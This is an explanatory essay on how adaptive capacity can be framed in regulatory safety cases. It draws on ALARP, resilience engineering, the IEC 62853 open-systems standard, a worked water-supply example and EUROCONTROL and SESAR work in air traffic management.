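# Whether adaptive capacity can be argued to a regulator in a safety case

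## Safety cases and adaptive capacity: the background

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that operates the system writes the safety case, and a regulator assesses it. In some industries, this assessment must take place before operation may begin. The method started in the nuclear industry and has since spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, aviation, cars, medical devices and defence.

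Adaptive capacity is the ability of a system, including its people and organisation, to adjust to conditions that nobody specifically prepared it for. Nurses, pilots and plant operators use it whenever a situation doesn't match the procedure. It is hard to argue in a safety case because the claim is about the future and there is no fixed list of hazards to check it against. Operators and regulators in air traffic management, healthcare, nuclear power, banking and medical software have all tried to express some form of it in terms a regulator can accept. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face the same problem.

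### What goes into a safety case

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to a series of disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. People concluded from these disasters that operators should have to argue explicitly that their plants are safe.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors in *Safety cases* what a safety case typically contains. It describes the facility and how it runs, analyses faults and hazards, and identifies the safety functions that have to keep working (such as cooling the fuel) and the equipment and people that perform them. This material provides the basis for operating limits, maintenance schedules, training requirements and emergency plans that staff can use. A summary report at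 the top gives the main hazards and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all the measures in place.

The documents in a safety case link claims to evidence through arguments. A claim is a verifiable assertion. ONR's example is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products "in normal operation and anticipated faults". The argument gives the reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence includes calculations, test results, operating records and data on human performance. Most of the difficulty with adaptive capacity arises because claims like this one cover anticipated faults, while adaptive capacity is meant for handling unanticipated ones.

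Most safety arguments are inductive, as Hawkins notes, so the evidence makes the claim probable but doesn't prove it. The usual model comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who split an argument into the claim, the data, the warrant that connects them, the backing for the warrant, a qualifier stating how strongly the conclusion holds, and the rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the claim would fail. In *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) urged operators to write to this model. They complained that many operators tried to present a favourable picture of their sites, and argued that these operators would have been more believable if they had set out their assumptions and limitations.

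The dutyholder, the organisation with legal responsibility for the plant, writes the safety case. ONR announced its current guide in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), saying it wanted safety cases to go back to being practical documents that dutyholders use to run their sites, rather than paperwork for the regulator.

Under the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a British offshore production platform may not start operating until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must submit the case at least six months before starting, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period, and must review it thoroughly at least every five years. The regulator can order revisions, suspend the case if it rejects those revisions (which stops operation), or prohibit operation if it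 thinks the measures against a major accident are insufficient. Conlin and colleagues divide the regulator's work into validation, which means judging whether the reasoning is complete and strong enough to support the claim, and verification, which means checking the data and confirming that what the dutyholder describes really happens.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law requires the dutyholder to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not to zero. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, explains the test to its new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The definition comes from Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The dutyholder must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and must act unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

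ALARP is therefore weighted towards safety. If a measure costs C and averts harm valued at B, an ordinary cost-benefit test requires the measure only when B exceeds C. Under ALARP, the dutyholder must adopt it unless C is grossly larger than B, and the larger the initial risk, the higher the ratio of C to B the dutyholder may have to accept. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m is grossly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevents an explosion capable of killing 150 people.

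Inspectors usually compare the dutyholder's measures with recognised good practice, and nobody weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. A new technology may have no good practice to compare with, and then the dutyholder has to do that weighing from first principles. This is hard to do for adaptive capacity, because it requires at least a rough judgement of how much risk a measure removes. An extra engineer on the night shift has a known salary, but nobody knows how much harm that engineer will avert in a situation nobody has imagined, so the post appears in the comparison only as a cost.

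### The list of hazards, and what lies outside it

Regulators want a complete list of hazards. An offshore operator must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and ONR expects a nuclear dutyholder to identify and analyse "all the potential faults and hazards" across the intended modes of operation. The safety argument then usually addresses each hazard in turn.

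Hawkins gives the small example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The developer supports it by making a separate claim about each credible hazard in the hazard log, the running record of everything the analysts have identified as able to cause harm. These claims are that the developer has adequately addressed the risk of low blood sugar, of high blood sugar and of infection. Each claim then needs its own argument and evidence.

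The argument that a pump is adequately safe because every hazard on the list has been dealt with assumes that nothing important is missing from the list. Evidence for this assumption is always indirect, because nobody can inspect missing entries. It can include the analysts' competence, a systematic method and the absence of other problems in similar pumps. Offshore operators have some legal leeway here, since their demonstration has to cover only what they can reasonably be expected to address when they submit the case.

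Hazards can be missing from a log for several reasons. When a technology is new, analysts may not think of them. Analysts may also consider an event but leave it out because its probability or severity seemed too low for formal treatment. Sometimes each condition is familiar, and the danger comes from several occurring together.

People sometimes prepare safety cases badly. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and fourteen service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had "missed the key dangers" and that careful, skilled work on it would have prevented the loss. The accident shows that a safety case can have all its paperwork and still omit a fatal hazard. It is poor evidence about surprises that no analyst could have foreseen, because these dangers were knowable.

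A conventional safety case offers some protection against accidents whose causes nobody listed. Defence in depth, the use of several barriers so that one failure does not lead straight to harm, will stop some of them. Emergency plans and training also help, but planners write the plans for the scenarios in the analysis. When a failure is new, the case may not specify who would notice it, whether they would have the authority to act, or what resources they would have. Conlin and colleagues found safety reports especially weak on organisation, since most described the dutyholder's safety management system without arguing that it was fit to manage the hazards.

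### From robustness to adaptive capacity

Robustness is the ability to handle disturbances that people expected and planned for, while adaptive capacity is the ability to handle those that the plans don't cover. Woltjer, Haraldsson and colleagues worked on both for a European research programme in air traffic management (ATM). In *Resilience in ATM operations*, they call training, procedures, fallback modes and contingency plans the "base adaptive capacity" of the system, though under the stricter definitions these are mostly robustness. They argue that nobody will ever work through every situation that a system will meet in its lifetime, and that some events will not quite match the conditions that trigger the planned response. Handling those events depends mostly on people, who spot problems, shift attention and find other ways to reach the same goal.

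Air traffic controllers normally try to keep aircraft safely separated and traffic flowing efficiently. If they lose their traffic display, they give up on efficient flow and concentrate on keeping aircraft apart by whatever means they have. The hazard log may well include the loss of a display and a backup procedure for it, and to that extent the response is robustness. But the log cannot include the traffic on that particular afternoon, so the controllers have to decide at the time which aircraft to call first and which neighbouring sector to ask for help. They have also changed what counts as doing the job well, and a list of component failures has no obvious place to record that change.

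Resilience engineering is the field that studies how systems build, keep and lose this capacity. One of its founders, Erik Hollnagel, divides resilience into four abilities, now usually called the four potentials. Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, describes them roughly as follows:

- To respond is to fit prepared responses to the actual conditions, which often differ from the expected ones.
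- To monitor is to keep watch on whatever is critical or could soon become so, the system's own performance included.
- To anticipate is to look further ahead, to disruptions and pressures that may never arrive.
- To learn is to take the right lessons from experience and change procedures, roles or the organisation to match.

A centre that got through a display failure last year and changed nothing afterwards has responded and has not learned.

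This rests on a different idea of safety. Safety-I is the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong, while Safety-II is the view that it means being able to succeed under varying conditions, so that as much as possible goes right. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013) gives the example of one event in 10,000 ending badly. A Safety-I analyst studies that event, while a Safety-II analyst also wants to understand the other 9,999.

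Those 9,999 are worth studying because work as procedures and managers describe it (work-as-imagined) differs from work as people carry it out (work-as-done). People adjust to missing time, missing information and odd circumstances, and when the adjustment succeeds nobody reports it. An author who never sees the work done will put work-as-imagined into the safety case. The Nimrod again shows how wide the gap can be. ONR recounts that operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the original safety case existed.

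### Whether a regulator should accept it

Hollnagel argues for taking adaptation seriously because designers can secure safety in advance only if a system is "tractable". They must know how it works and be able to describe it fairly quickly and without too much detail, and it must not change while they do so. Many modern systems meet none of these conditions. Their descriptions remain incomplete, which leaves their procedures incomplete too, and people have to adjust what they do to fill the gaps. Resilience engineers conclude that a safety case without adaptation omits much of what keeps the system safe.

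The omission can affect approval decisions. Woltjer and colleagues point out that controllers handle unexpected trouble partly by improvising whom they contact and what they say, and that automated communication is likely to affect this ability. Assessors who look only at the hazard log could approve the automation as an improvement without noticing any loss of this ability.

Sceptics answer that a regulator cannot grant a licence on the basis of a promise. They can draw most of this objection from ONR and from Conlin and colleagues, although neither set out to criticise resilience engineering. ONR wants verifiable evidence, and its symptoms of a weak safety case include poorly substantiated claims that operators will act in time, and over-reliance on administrative controls to make up for engineering that has not been properly justified. Conlin and colleagues observe that engineers can forecast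 component failures with more certainty than anyone can forecast a team's performance on a complex problem. A clean safety record is weak evidence, because catastrophes are rare. To avoid paying for an expensive barrier, a dutyholder might also claim that its people will cope without one.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hollnagel wants the management of adaptation to complement safety by design, which he still gives a large role. Regulators already accept claims about what people will do, provided that someone substantiates them. The conventional approach also lacks a track record that would entitle its defenders to demand certainty from others. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence that safety cases deliver the benefits their proponents describe, though they stress that such evidence is hard to get for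 any safety method.

The sceptics' objections are strongest against a bare assurance that the system will handle whatever comes. A narrower claim might withstand their objections, depending on how the dutyholder words it. The first question is whether anyone can state a claim about adaptive capacity precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. If so, could the dutyholder gather evidence for it before the event that would test it? And could a regulator, from outside the organisation, audit whether the capacity exists and whether it is still there a year later?

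## How a claim about future adaptation can be worded

"Our staff will adapt" is useless to a regulator, because no result could show it false. Whatever goes wrong, the operator can reply that the staff adapted as well as anyone could have. More precise wordings fall into four kinds:

- An outcome claim is that the system will cope with whatever happens.
- A response claim is that the operator will detect and contain a stated class of events within a stated time.
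- A capability claim is that stated people, equipment, authority and reserves are in place now.
- A process claim is that the operator follows a stated procedure for monitoring, learning and revising.

Suppose a water company takes water from a river, treats it and pipes it to a town. The company and its figures are invented. The company could put any of these sentences in its safety case to show that it can handle contamination nobody has planned for.

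| Kind | Sample sentence | What would show it false | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Whatever enters the river, nobody will fall ill from our water." | One person falls ill from the water | The water is safe |
| Response | "If a substance that our monitors can register enters the intake, we will cut off the supply within five hours." | A drill or a real event in which the supply is still running after five hours | The town is safe from those substances, if five hours is soon enough |
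| Capability | "Two operators who can shut off the supply, and may do so without asking anyone, are always on site." | An unannounced visit that finds one operator, or two who must ring a manager first | Somebody could stop the supply, if they realised that they should |
| Process | "We review every alarm within 14 days and correct any procedure that the review finds faulty." | An alarm in the log with no review after 14 days | The company has a chance to learn from past alarms |

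The outcome claim is the one the town cares about, and a single illness would refute it. But that illness would be the accident itself, and the regulator has to decide without waiting for one. The company could instead claim that illness is very unlikely, but then it needs a source for the probability. Car makers already have this problem. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although no component has failed, and it requires an argument that "unknown triggering conditions", situations that would expose a weakness nobody has found yet, are acceptably unlikely. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the unknown conditions that remain, and that some always remain in complex systems.

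An inspector could check the process claim in a morning by comparing the alarm log with the reviews, but the company could review every alarm on time and still draw the wrong lesson from each. In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a talk on how such arguments work in practice, Bloomfield (2010) sums up the process argument as "We have tried very hard". Hawkins would keep claims like this out of the core of a safety case, the risk argument, which may contain only things that play a direct part in the causal chain leading to a hazard. The quality of a process and the competence of staff go into a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons for trusting the risk argument. By that rule, the response claim belongs in the core, since cutting off the supply breaks the chain between the river and the people drinking the water. The capability claim is harder to place, because having two operators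 on site doesn't break the chain until they act.

Claims that are easier to check in advance tend to provide less evidence of safety. They are usually about the present or the past, so drawing conclusions about the future from them takes further assumptions. To get from process to capability, the company must assume that its reviews keep the right people and equipment in place. To get from capability to response, it must assume that those people will notice the problem and act in time. To get from response to outcome, it must assume that the stated class of events includes everything that matters. A safety case can contain all four kinds of claim, provided that it argues for each step. The trade-off doesn't always hold, since a promise to cut off the supply within thirty days would take as much effort to test as the five-hour promise but would provide almost no evidence of safety.

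Response claims seem most useful to a regulator, because a drill can show them to be false and they bear directly on harm. They resemble what Bloomfield calls a restoration argument, which is that any failure "can be detected and recovered from". Bloomfield compares the system to a beast. One can argue that it has no teeth, that it is in a cage, or that somebody can always put it back in the cage. The last argument sets no time limit, so it would still hold if the beast were loose for a day before somebody put it back.

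A claim can cover events that nobody has foreseen by describing them by their effect. *Open systems dependability* (IEC 62853, 2018), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, takes this approach. It accepts that nobody can prevent unanticipated causes, and advises operators to identify their key functions, work out what losing each would lead to, and protect them with redundancy or fast recovery. A hospital can then promise that its generator will start within seconds of any loss of mains power, without listing the reasons why the power might fail. This works when the harm comes from losing a function that somebody can name. It is less help to the water company, whose pumps and pipes may be running perfectly while they deliver poisonous water.

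### Whether the response comes in time

A response claim protects people only if the response finishes before the harm begins:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to serious harm**

Both periods start when the event starts. The time to act ends when the measure has taken effect, which may be long after someone orders it.

The water company takes a sample at the intake every 60 minutes, and its laboratory takes 90 minutes to analyse it. A contaminant that arrives just after a sample can go unnoticed for 150 minutes. The duty manager then needs up to 45 minutes to confirm the result and decide, and a crew needs 60 minutes to shut the valves. The total is 255 minutes, which is within the promised five hours. Water normally takes six hours, or 360 minutes, to travel from the intake to the nearest tap, so the company has 105 minutes to spare.

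On a hot day the town uses more water, so the journey takes only four hours and the response finishes 15 minutes too late. Everyone has worked as fast as before and the five-hour claim is still true, but people drink contaminated water. If the company samples every 30 minutes instead, the total falls to 225 minutes and the condition holds again, with 15 minutes to spare.

Those were worst-case figures, and real delays vary. If each of the three stages keeps to its limit 95 times in 100, and the delays are independent, all three do so only about 86 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A quick decision may make up for a slow analysis, but the company shouldn't count on this, because a confusing event is likely to slow every stage at once.

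When a failure is new, the time to harm is the term people know least about. The other three describe the company, which can time its laboratory, manager and crew in as many exercises as it needs to justify the claim. The time to harm depends on the contaminant and on the people who drink it. Toxicologists can say how much of a familiar pesticide is dangerous, but with a substance nobody has studied, one glass might hurt someone or a year's drinking might do nothing. An exercise can't measure this time, because whoever designs it has to make the number up. Detection is also harder when a failure is new, since a monitor measures only what somebody chose to measure, but the company can at least test which substances its monitors miss.

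Sometimes the operator can put a lower limit on the time to harm without knowing the cause. No contaminant in the river can reach a tap before the water does, so a storage tank that adds three hours to the journey adds three hours for every substance, including unknown ones. Bloomfield lists this kind of "grace time" among the things that let a system recover from an error before it becomes a failure. An inspector can check a tank much more easily than a prediction about toxicity. However, the tank does not delay a contaminant that leaks into the pipes downstream of it.

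If the first event is itself irreversible harm, the time to harm is zero. Detecting, deciding and acting always take time, so no response can meet the condition. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the loss of secret information as an example of a harm from which nobody can recover, and a stolen copy of an AI model would be another. The operator then has to prevent the event or begin the response earlier, at a warning sign. IEC's definition of failure response includes action taken when somebody predicts a failure. But people need some idea of what a warning sign indicates in order to recognise it, and with a new failure they may have none. The operator can still promise to stop the second event and any later ones, which is useful if the regulator can tolerate the first.

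### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false even though its evidence is true. The water company may have accurate records of twenty drills in which its crew shut the valves within the hour. The claim is still false if the crew is across town mending a burst main when a real contamination happens.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat a defeater as a claim that a critic can make against any part of the argument. Before the case is finished, its author must refute each defeater with further argument and evidence, or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters can stay in the case so that an assessor with the same doubt can see the answer. This should help against confirmation bias, which Hawkins lists among the main criticisms of safety cases. Authors who presume that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that agrees with them.

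Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished safety argument to be so complete that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the verdict. I can't see how an outcome claim about unforeseen events could meet that standard, because it is about information nobody has conceived of.

A response claim works better. A river could contain any number of contaminants, but a crew can fail to shut a valve in far fewer ways, and most of these are the same whatever the contaminant. Four of them matter especially for adaptation.

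Staff may already be committed elsewhere. The capability claim that two operators are always on site can be true while both are busy with other work. Organisations with little slack tend to give their reserve staff routine tasks, so people listed on the rota as reserves may be unavailable. The company can refute this defeater by keeping staff who may not be given other duties, but it has to pay them even when they are not needed.

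Operators may fail to recognise a warning. *総合信頼性ライフサイクルモデルOSD-LCMの概要* (Kinoshita, Takeyama and Morita, 2022), a Japanese overview of a method for managing systems that keep changing, proposes that operators list in advance the data that indicate a failure, a change or normal running. Since such lists always have gaps, data that match none of them go to a person, who has to judge on the spot whether something is wrong. A person also judges readings that count as normal but seem odd to the operator, and anything that looks odd in a quantity nobody had thought to monitor. If the operator's suspicion proves right, the team updates the lists. The rule is sensible, but it relies on operators noticing when something is odd, and they may become less alert after years without trouble.

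An operator may see the problem and have no authority to stop the system. If the only person who can approve a shutdown is asleep, the company can't put an upper limit on how long it will take to decide. Kinoshita and colleagues name a person responsible for each phase of a system's life, and hold whoever judges the unexpected data responsible for that judgement. This makes it clear who decides, but an operator who will have to answer for a needless shutdown may wait for one more sample. Written permission to stop without asking would help, though examples of people who used it wrongly and kept their jobs would help more.

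Finally, several events may happen at once. A flood can contaminate the river, cut power to the laboratory and block the crew's road, but most drills would test only one of these at a time. Bloomfield's list of hidden links between infrastructures includes shared resources, floods and maintenance teams. If the laboratory and the crew are each available 95% of the time, the company might expect to have both about 90% of the time, but that figure assumes they fail independently, and a flood can make both unavailable. Kinoshita and colleagues open a separate file for each failure so that people can work on several in parallel, but the company would still need a second crew to do this.

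### Open systems dependability

IEC 62853 is an attempt to address unforeseen change in an assurance case, a broader form of safety case that can concern properties other than safety. It grew out of DEOS, a Japanese research project on dependable computer systems. The DEOS researchers, much like Hollnagel, thought that nobody can understand modern systems completely, and concluded that these systems will always contain the causes of future failures. They proposed a process with two cycles, one for adapting the system when its aims or surroundings change and one for acting at once when something fails. They also developed the D-Case, a method for recording what the parties have agreed, with the claims, evidence and assumptions behind it. Kinoshita, Takeyama and colleagues (2019) recount in *開放系総合信頼性の標準化* how an IEC committee refined these ideas into the standard, published in June 2018.

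The standard defines resilience as "adaptive capacity in a complex and changing environment". It applies to "open systems", whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time and look different to different people. Its requirements fall under four "process views", each grouping the activities related to one concern. Under Consensus Building, the parties agree what the system is for and develop enough common understanding to act in situations the agreement doesn't cover. Accountability Achievement establishes beforehand who must answer for a broken agreement and what remedy they owe. Failure Response covers immediate action to keep the service going, and Change Accommodation covers keeping the system fit for its purpose as conditions change. IEC considers it crucial to have a case that assures all four, and provides an example template.

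*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers a template for self-driving vehicles in which the top claim is that the deployed vehicle will continue to be safe and effective in the future. Three claims support it: that the changes the parties have agreed are adequate, that people will implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The third leads to a regress, because the infrastructure may also have to change, and so may the arrangements for changing it. The template stops after a limited number of levels. It also records a defeater, that change may come from an unexpected source, and uses incident records and audits as evidence against it. These can show that the operator is looking for new kinds of change, but not that it has found them all.

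The regress is easier to avoid when designers know every possible adaptation beforehand. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) deals with software that changes its own behaviour while running. It classifies adaptations by their effect on safety-critical functions and on the safety case, and sets obligations that the case must meet for each class. An engineer's improvised actions are not classified in advance in this way.

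Classified by the four kinds, the top claim in the vehicle template is an outcome claim, but most of the support beneath it is process: change plans, reviews, procedures and sign-offs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) make almost the same point in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They write that the claim that a system will be "OK in future" is about its life cycle, meaning how people develop, run and revise it, and not about the system itself. A claim about the life cycle is much easier to audit, but an operator could do everything the life cycle requires and still have an accident.

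Some of the standard's requirements come closer to capability and response claims. Bloomfield and colleagues applied the Failure Response view to a fictitious automated baggage service. They required its operator to identify the key functions, which an inspector could check, and to prepare specific responses to expected faults and a default response to unexpected ones. But they kept the standard's wording that the service should continue "as much as possible", with the least possible disruption. No observation could disprove a claim to meet this requirement, since the operator can always say that more wasn't possible. Flexibility of response is the part of the requirements closest to adaptive capacity, and they concluded that it needed evaluating throughout the life cycle, especially in operation, so they couldn't settle it on paper before the service began.

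The standard's emphasis on accountability partly makes up for this. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that assurance about the future can't be perfect, so provision for remedies is a major basis for accepting these systems. That is reasonable for lost baggage, where the operator can pay compensation, but much less so for a poisoned town. To satisfy a safety regulator, the operator would have to replace "as much as possible" with a class of events and a number of minutes, and show that this is shorter than the time to harm.

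## Air traffic management: from white paper to assessment guidance

EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, launched a project in January 2007 to find out what resilience engineering could do for air traffic safety. The project team, which included Hollnagel, reported in September 2009 in *A White Paper on Resilience Engineering for ATM*. The team was still testing whether the approach was feasible. They hoped to develop it into "an additional tool for safety cases" before SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, entered its implementation phase in 2013.

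The team was worried about accidents like the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. People could explain it afterwards by a combination of several factors, but few would have found that combination credible beforehand. Because air traffic control already had many layers of protection, the team expected the remaining accidents to come more from coincidences in the ordinary variation of people's work than from failures. A hazard log that lists only failures would leave out these coincidences.

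### FRAM and the altitude warning

The team's leading method was FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. An analyst using it asks how small variations in several activities could reinforce each other until something goes badly wrong. Macchi, Hollnagel and Leonhard (2009), in *Resilience Engineering approach to safety assessment*, tried it on the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW), software that alerts a controller when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground or an obstacle, or is leaving its approach path. FRAM has five steps:

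1. Define the purpose. An analyst can use FRAM to investigate a past accident or to assess a future change. Macchi and colleagues wanted to find the risks that might come with introducing the approach-path warnings.
2. Identify the functions, which are activities that other activities depend on. The analyst describes each one by its input, output, preconditions, resources, time and control. With the help of controllers and safety experts, the researchers arrived at 21 functions. Twelve were ordinary control work such as monitoring traffic, four concerned the warning system, and five were organisational, such as managing competence.
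3. Assess how much the output of each function could vary. The researchers rated outputs as precise, acceptable or imprecise, and as too early, on time or too late.
4. Look for places where the variations could combine. The researchers proposed a simple rule for this: the quality of a function's output is the median of the qualities of whatever feeds into it.
5. Develop countermeasures, which usually dampen the variation. The MSAW study stopped before this step.

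In the researchers' scenario, two aircraft approach Stuttgart airport. Someone has enabled the warning system imprecisely, so the software calculates alerts but the controller's screen doesn't show them. This makes no difference until the controller clears the first aircraft to descend and turn towards the runway a little too early. The software calculates an alert, but the controller doesn't see it and notices the danger later than they would have with a warning.

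A conventional analyst would probably have thought of an alert that fails to appear. FRAM's contribution was to combine the missing alert with an early clearance, which nobody would call a failure. But the researchers put both variations into the scenario themselves, in what they called a "paper and pencil" simulation, so the study can't show how often the two would coincide. The delay in the controller's monitoring also came from the researchers, who reasonably judged that a controller without a warning will spot the danger later. The median rule couldn't have produced it, because everything that fed into the monitoring was on time or early.

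This result gives only a rating, "too late". To use it in a response claim, the air traffic control provider would need the delay in seconds, to compare with the time left before the aircraft reaches the ground. FRAM can also add useful entries to a hazard log, but these are combinations that an analyst has thought of. A regulator can't use it to judge how well controllers would handle a combination that no analyst had anticipated.

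### Counting what goes right

In 2013 EUROCONTROL published its second white paper, on Safety-I and Safety-II, and a healthcare version followed in 2015. EUROCONTROL first points out that aviation rarely fails. In 2012, airlines had 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights, or one per 500,000. The flights without an accident also depended on people adjusting, since air traffic management is not "tractable" in Hollnagel's sense. EUROCONTROL concludes that the same adjustments produce both successes and failures, so an organisation that tries to stop people adjusting will also lose some of its successes.

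EUROCONTROL also argues that defining safety as the presence of things going right lets managers demonstrate improvement, because they have plenty to count and a higher count means more safety. If safety is defined as the absence of accidents, a perfectly safe system gives them nothing to count, so they can't show that their efforts have worked.

The 2012 figures don't support this. Of the 37.5 million flights, 75 had accidents and 37,499,925 did not. With 150 accidents, flying would have been twice as dangerous, but the number of successful flights would have fallen by only 0.0002%. If airlines had also made 5% more flights, the number of successful flights would have risen by almost 1.9 million even though accidents had doubled.

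Using the percentage of flights that go right removes the effect of traffic growth, but this percentage equals 100% minus the accident rate, so it gives a regulator no new information. It also has the same problem that EUROCONTROL found in counting failures, because once every flight goes right, the figure is 100% and further effort cannot raise it.

Counting successes also treats them all as equal. A crew that lands with plenty of fuel and a crew that lands just above the legal minimum both count as successes. If crews gradually start landing with less fuel, the count stays the same while the margin for surprises shrinks. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, repeats a line from its latest annual review, "The absence of accidents does not mean the absence of risk", and warns that aviation's highest risks are vulnerable to "success-driven complacency".

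EUROCONTROL makes a stronger case when it recommends studying successes. Everyday adjustments are frequent and small, so observers can see how people make them and what they need to do so. An observer who recorded how much fuel crews had left would notice the habit changing, even in a year without accidents. A regulator could use those records as evidence about margins.

The paper is also relevant to the extra night-shift engineer, who counts only as a cost under ALARP. EUROCONTROL argues that money spent on making things go right improves everyday work even if no accident would have happened. If the engineer makes ordinary nights run better, there is less sacrifice to weigh against the risk. The operator would still have to show the improvement, but could do so within months.

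In its white paper, EUROCONTROL presents Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I and expects most existing methods to stay in use. The paper doesn't discuss safety cases, although the 2009 team had said its method would be used in them. It explains that regulators concentrate on failures because their job has historically been to protect the public from harm, because they are far from the daily work and seldom see it, and because a few failures are easier to count than many successes. Someone who wants a regulator to accept evidence from everyday work would have to deal in particular with the regulator's distance from that work, and the paper offers no procedure for doing so.

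### Ten principles for assessors

SESAR had meanwhile started its own project on resilience, numbered 16.01.02, in 2011. Woltjer and colleagues, who worked on it, describe two rounds of data collection. In the first, staff from two air navigation service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control, spent two one-week workshops analysing 15 incidents. Their template asked about prevention, recovery and mitigation, with some questions from a resilience questionnaire of Hollnagel's. In the second round, the researchers observed everyday work at three control towers, and interviewed controllers, managers and safety staff from several other towers and centres or met them in workshops. The incidents served mainly to produce principles of robustness. The everyday work was the main source for ten principles of resilience:

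| Principle | What the assessor should consider |
|---|---|
| Actual practice | How controllers, pilots, vehicle drivers and others really work, including techniques that no procedure describes |
| Goal trade-offs | What the change gives up in safety, capacity, cost or flexibility to gain something else |
| Adaptive capacity | What people have prepared for, and what happens when an event doesn't fit the preparations |
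| Human performance | Whether people keep the information and conditions they need to stay in control |
| Buffers and margins | How much slack remains when demand is high |
| Coordination | Whether people can still choose whom to contact, how, and what to say |
| Complexity and coupling | How a small variation in one place could spread unnoticed to others |
| Control time scales | How decisions made in long-range planning affect the work of the moment |
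| Timing and pacing | Whether tasks fit together in time, and whether any time is left as a buffer |
| Under-specification | How people will use tools and procedures differently from the way their designers intended |

An assessor can ask about all ten, but Woltjer and colleagues give none of them a threshold that a design could fail, so a team could discuss margins at length and still approve a change that leaves almost no margin.

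The third and fourth principles, on the "base" adaptive capacity and the human abilities that go beyond it, come closest to something a regulator could check. People can use those abilities only if they have the information they need and enough control over the situation. An assessor can find out whether a change takes away either of these, even without knowing what the next emergency will be.

Woltjer and colleagues give the example of controllers who use radar to guide each arriving aircraft to the runway on its own headings. This lets them fit in a late arrival, steer traffic round a storm or make room for an emergency, but no procedure sets out in detail how to do it. A new scheduling tool that manages traffic using set points along the route would change how much freedom they have to do this, and an assessor who read only the procedures could miss the loss. The provider could address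 this with a capability claim, for instance that controllers using the new tool will still be able to redirect any aircraft up to a stated distance from the runway.

One of the 15 incidents shows how such a claim might fail. A controller manually activated a flight in the computer system. The problem looked solved to the controller, but the system had sent the flight to the previous sector instead of the next one. The controller was free to improvise, but the software's designers had made different assumptions about how controllers solve problems. A claim that people can act should therefore be accompanied by a claim that they will find out what their action did.

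### What the workshops produced

The team delivered its guidance at the end of 2013, close to the date EUROCONTROL had hoped for. It was meant for inclusion in the Safety Reference Material (SRM), the process SESAR projects follow to assess the safety of a new concept. However, the guidance's central method was now a workshop. Woltjer, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues (2015) explain in *Towards understanding work-as-done in air traffic management safety assessment and design* that the workshop produces qualitative descriptions of how the principles apply to a service, first as people do the work today and then as they expect to do it after the change.

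They tried the method on a concept in which the aircraft and the ground share a predicted flight path, including times, and controllers assign the aircraft a time to reach a certain point. Their initial evaluation found that the method gave projects a vocabulary for discussing resilience and a way to document the discussion, and brought the discussion closer to operational practice. It also encouraged a broader view of how safety relates to business, environmental and other aims, and helped assessors describe properties that arise from the whole system. These improvements in how people talk about a design may well lead to safer designs, but the evaluation doesn't measure whether they do.

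The project team knew that this was missing. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* on 16.01.02 lists the need "to demonstrate, definitively, the benefits" of resilience engineering as one of three challenges for the future. The other two are making the principles easier to apply and spreading knowledge of the subject.

A second project, 16.06.01b, began in spring 2014 and refined the guidance by applying it to five SESAR solutions, the programme's term for new technologies and ways of working. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016) describes two main applications. The first was a remote tower, from which staff provide air traffic services to two quiet airports at once. The team studied versions of it for Sundsvall in Sweden and Bodø in Norway. The second was a set of procedures in which one aircraft keeps a given spacing behind another.

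The defeater from the river example, that the person who should respond may be busy elsewhere, also arises for the remote tower. Two quiet airports may seldom need much attention at the same time, but an emergency at one would draw attention away from the other. The team identified challenges in the design that could affect safety, and opportunities to make it more resilient. For the spacing procedures, they interviewed experienced staff about their strategies for handling varying conditions, and made recommendations on design, management and operation.

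The three smaller applications covered the shared flight paths, a way of merging arrivals in busy airspace, and planning across several sectors. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the results helped developers overcome several design problems. The team also concluded that any safety practitioner could do the analysis with suitable training and input from experienced operational staff.

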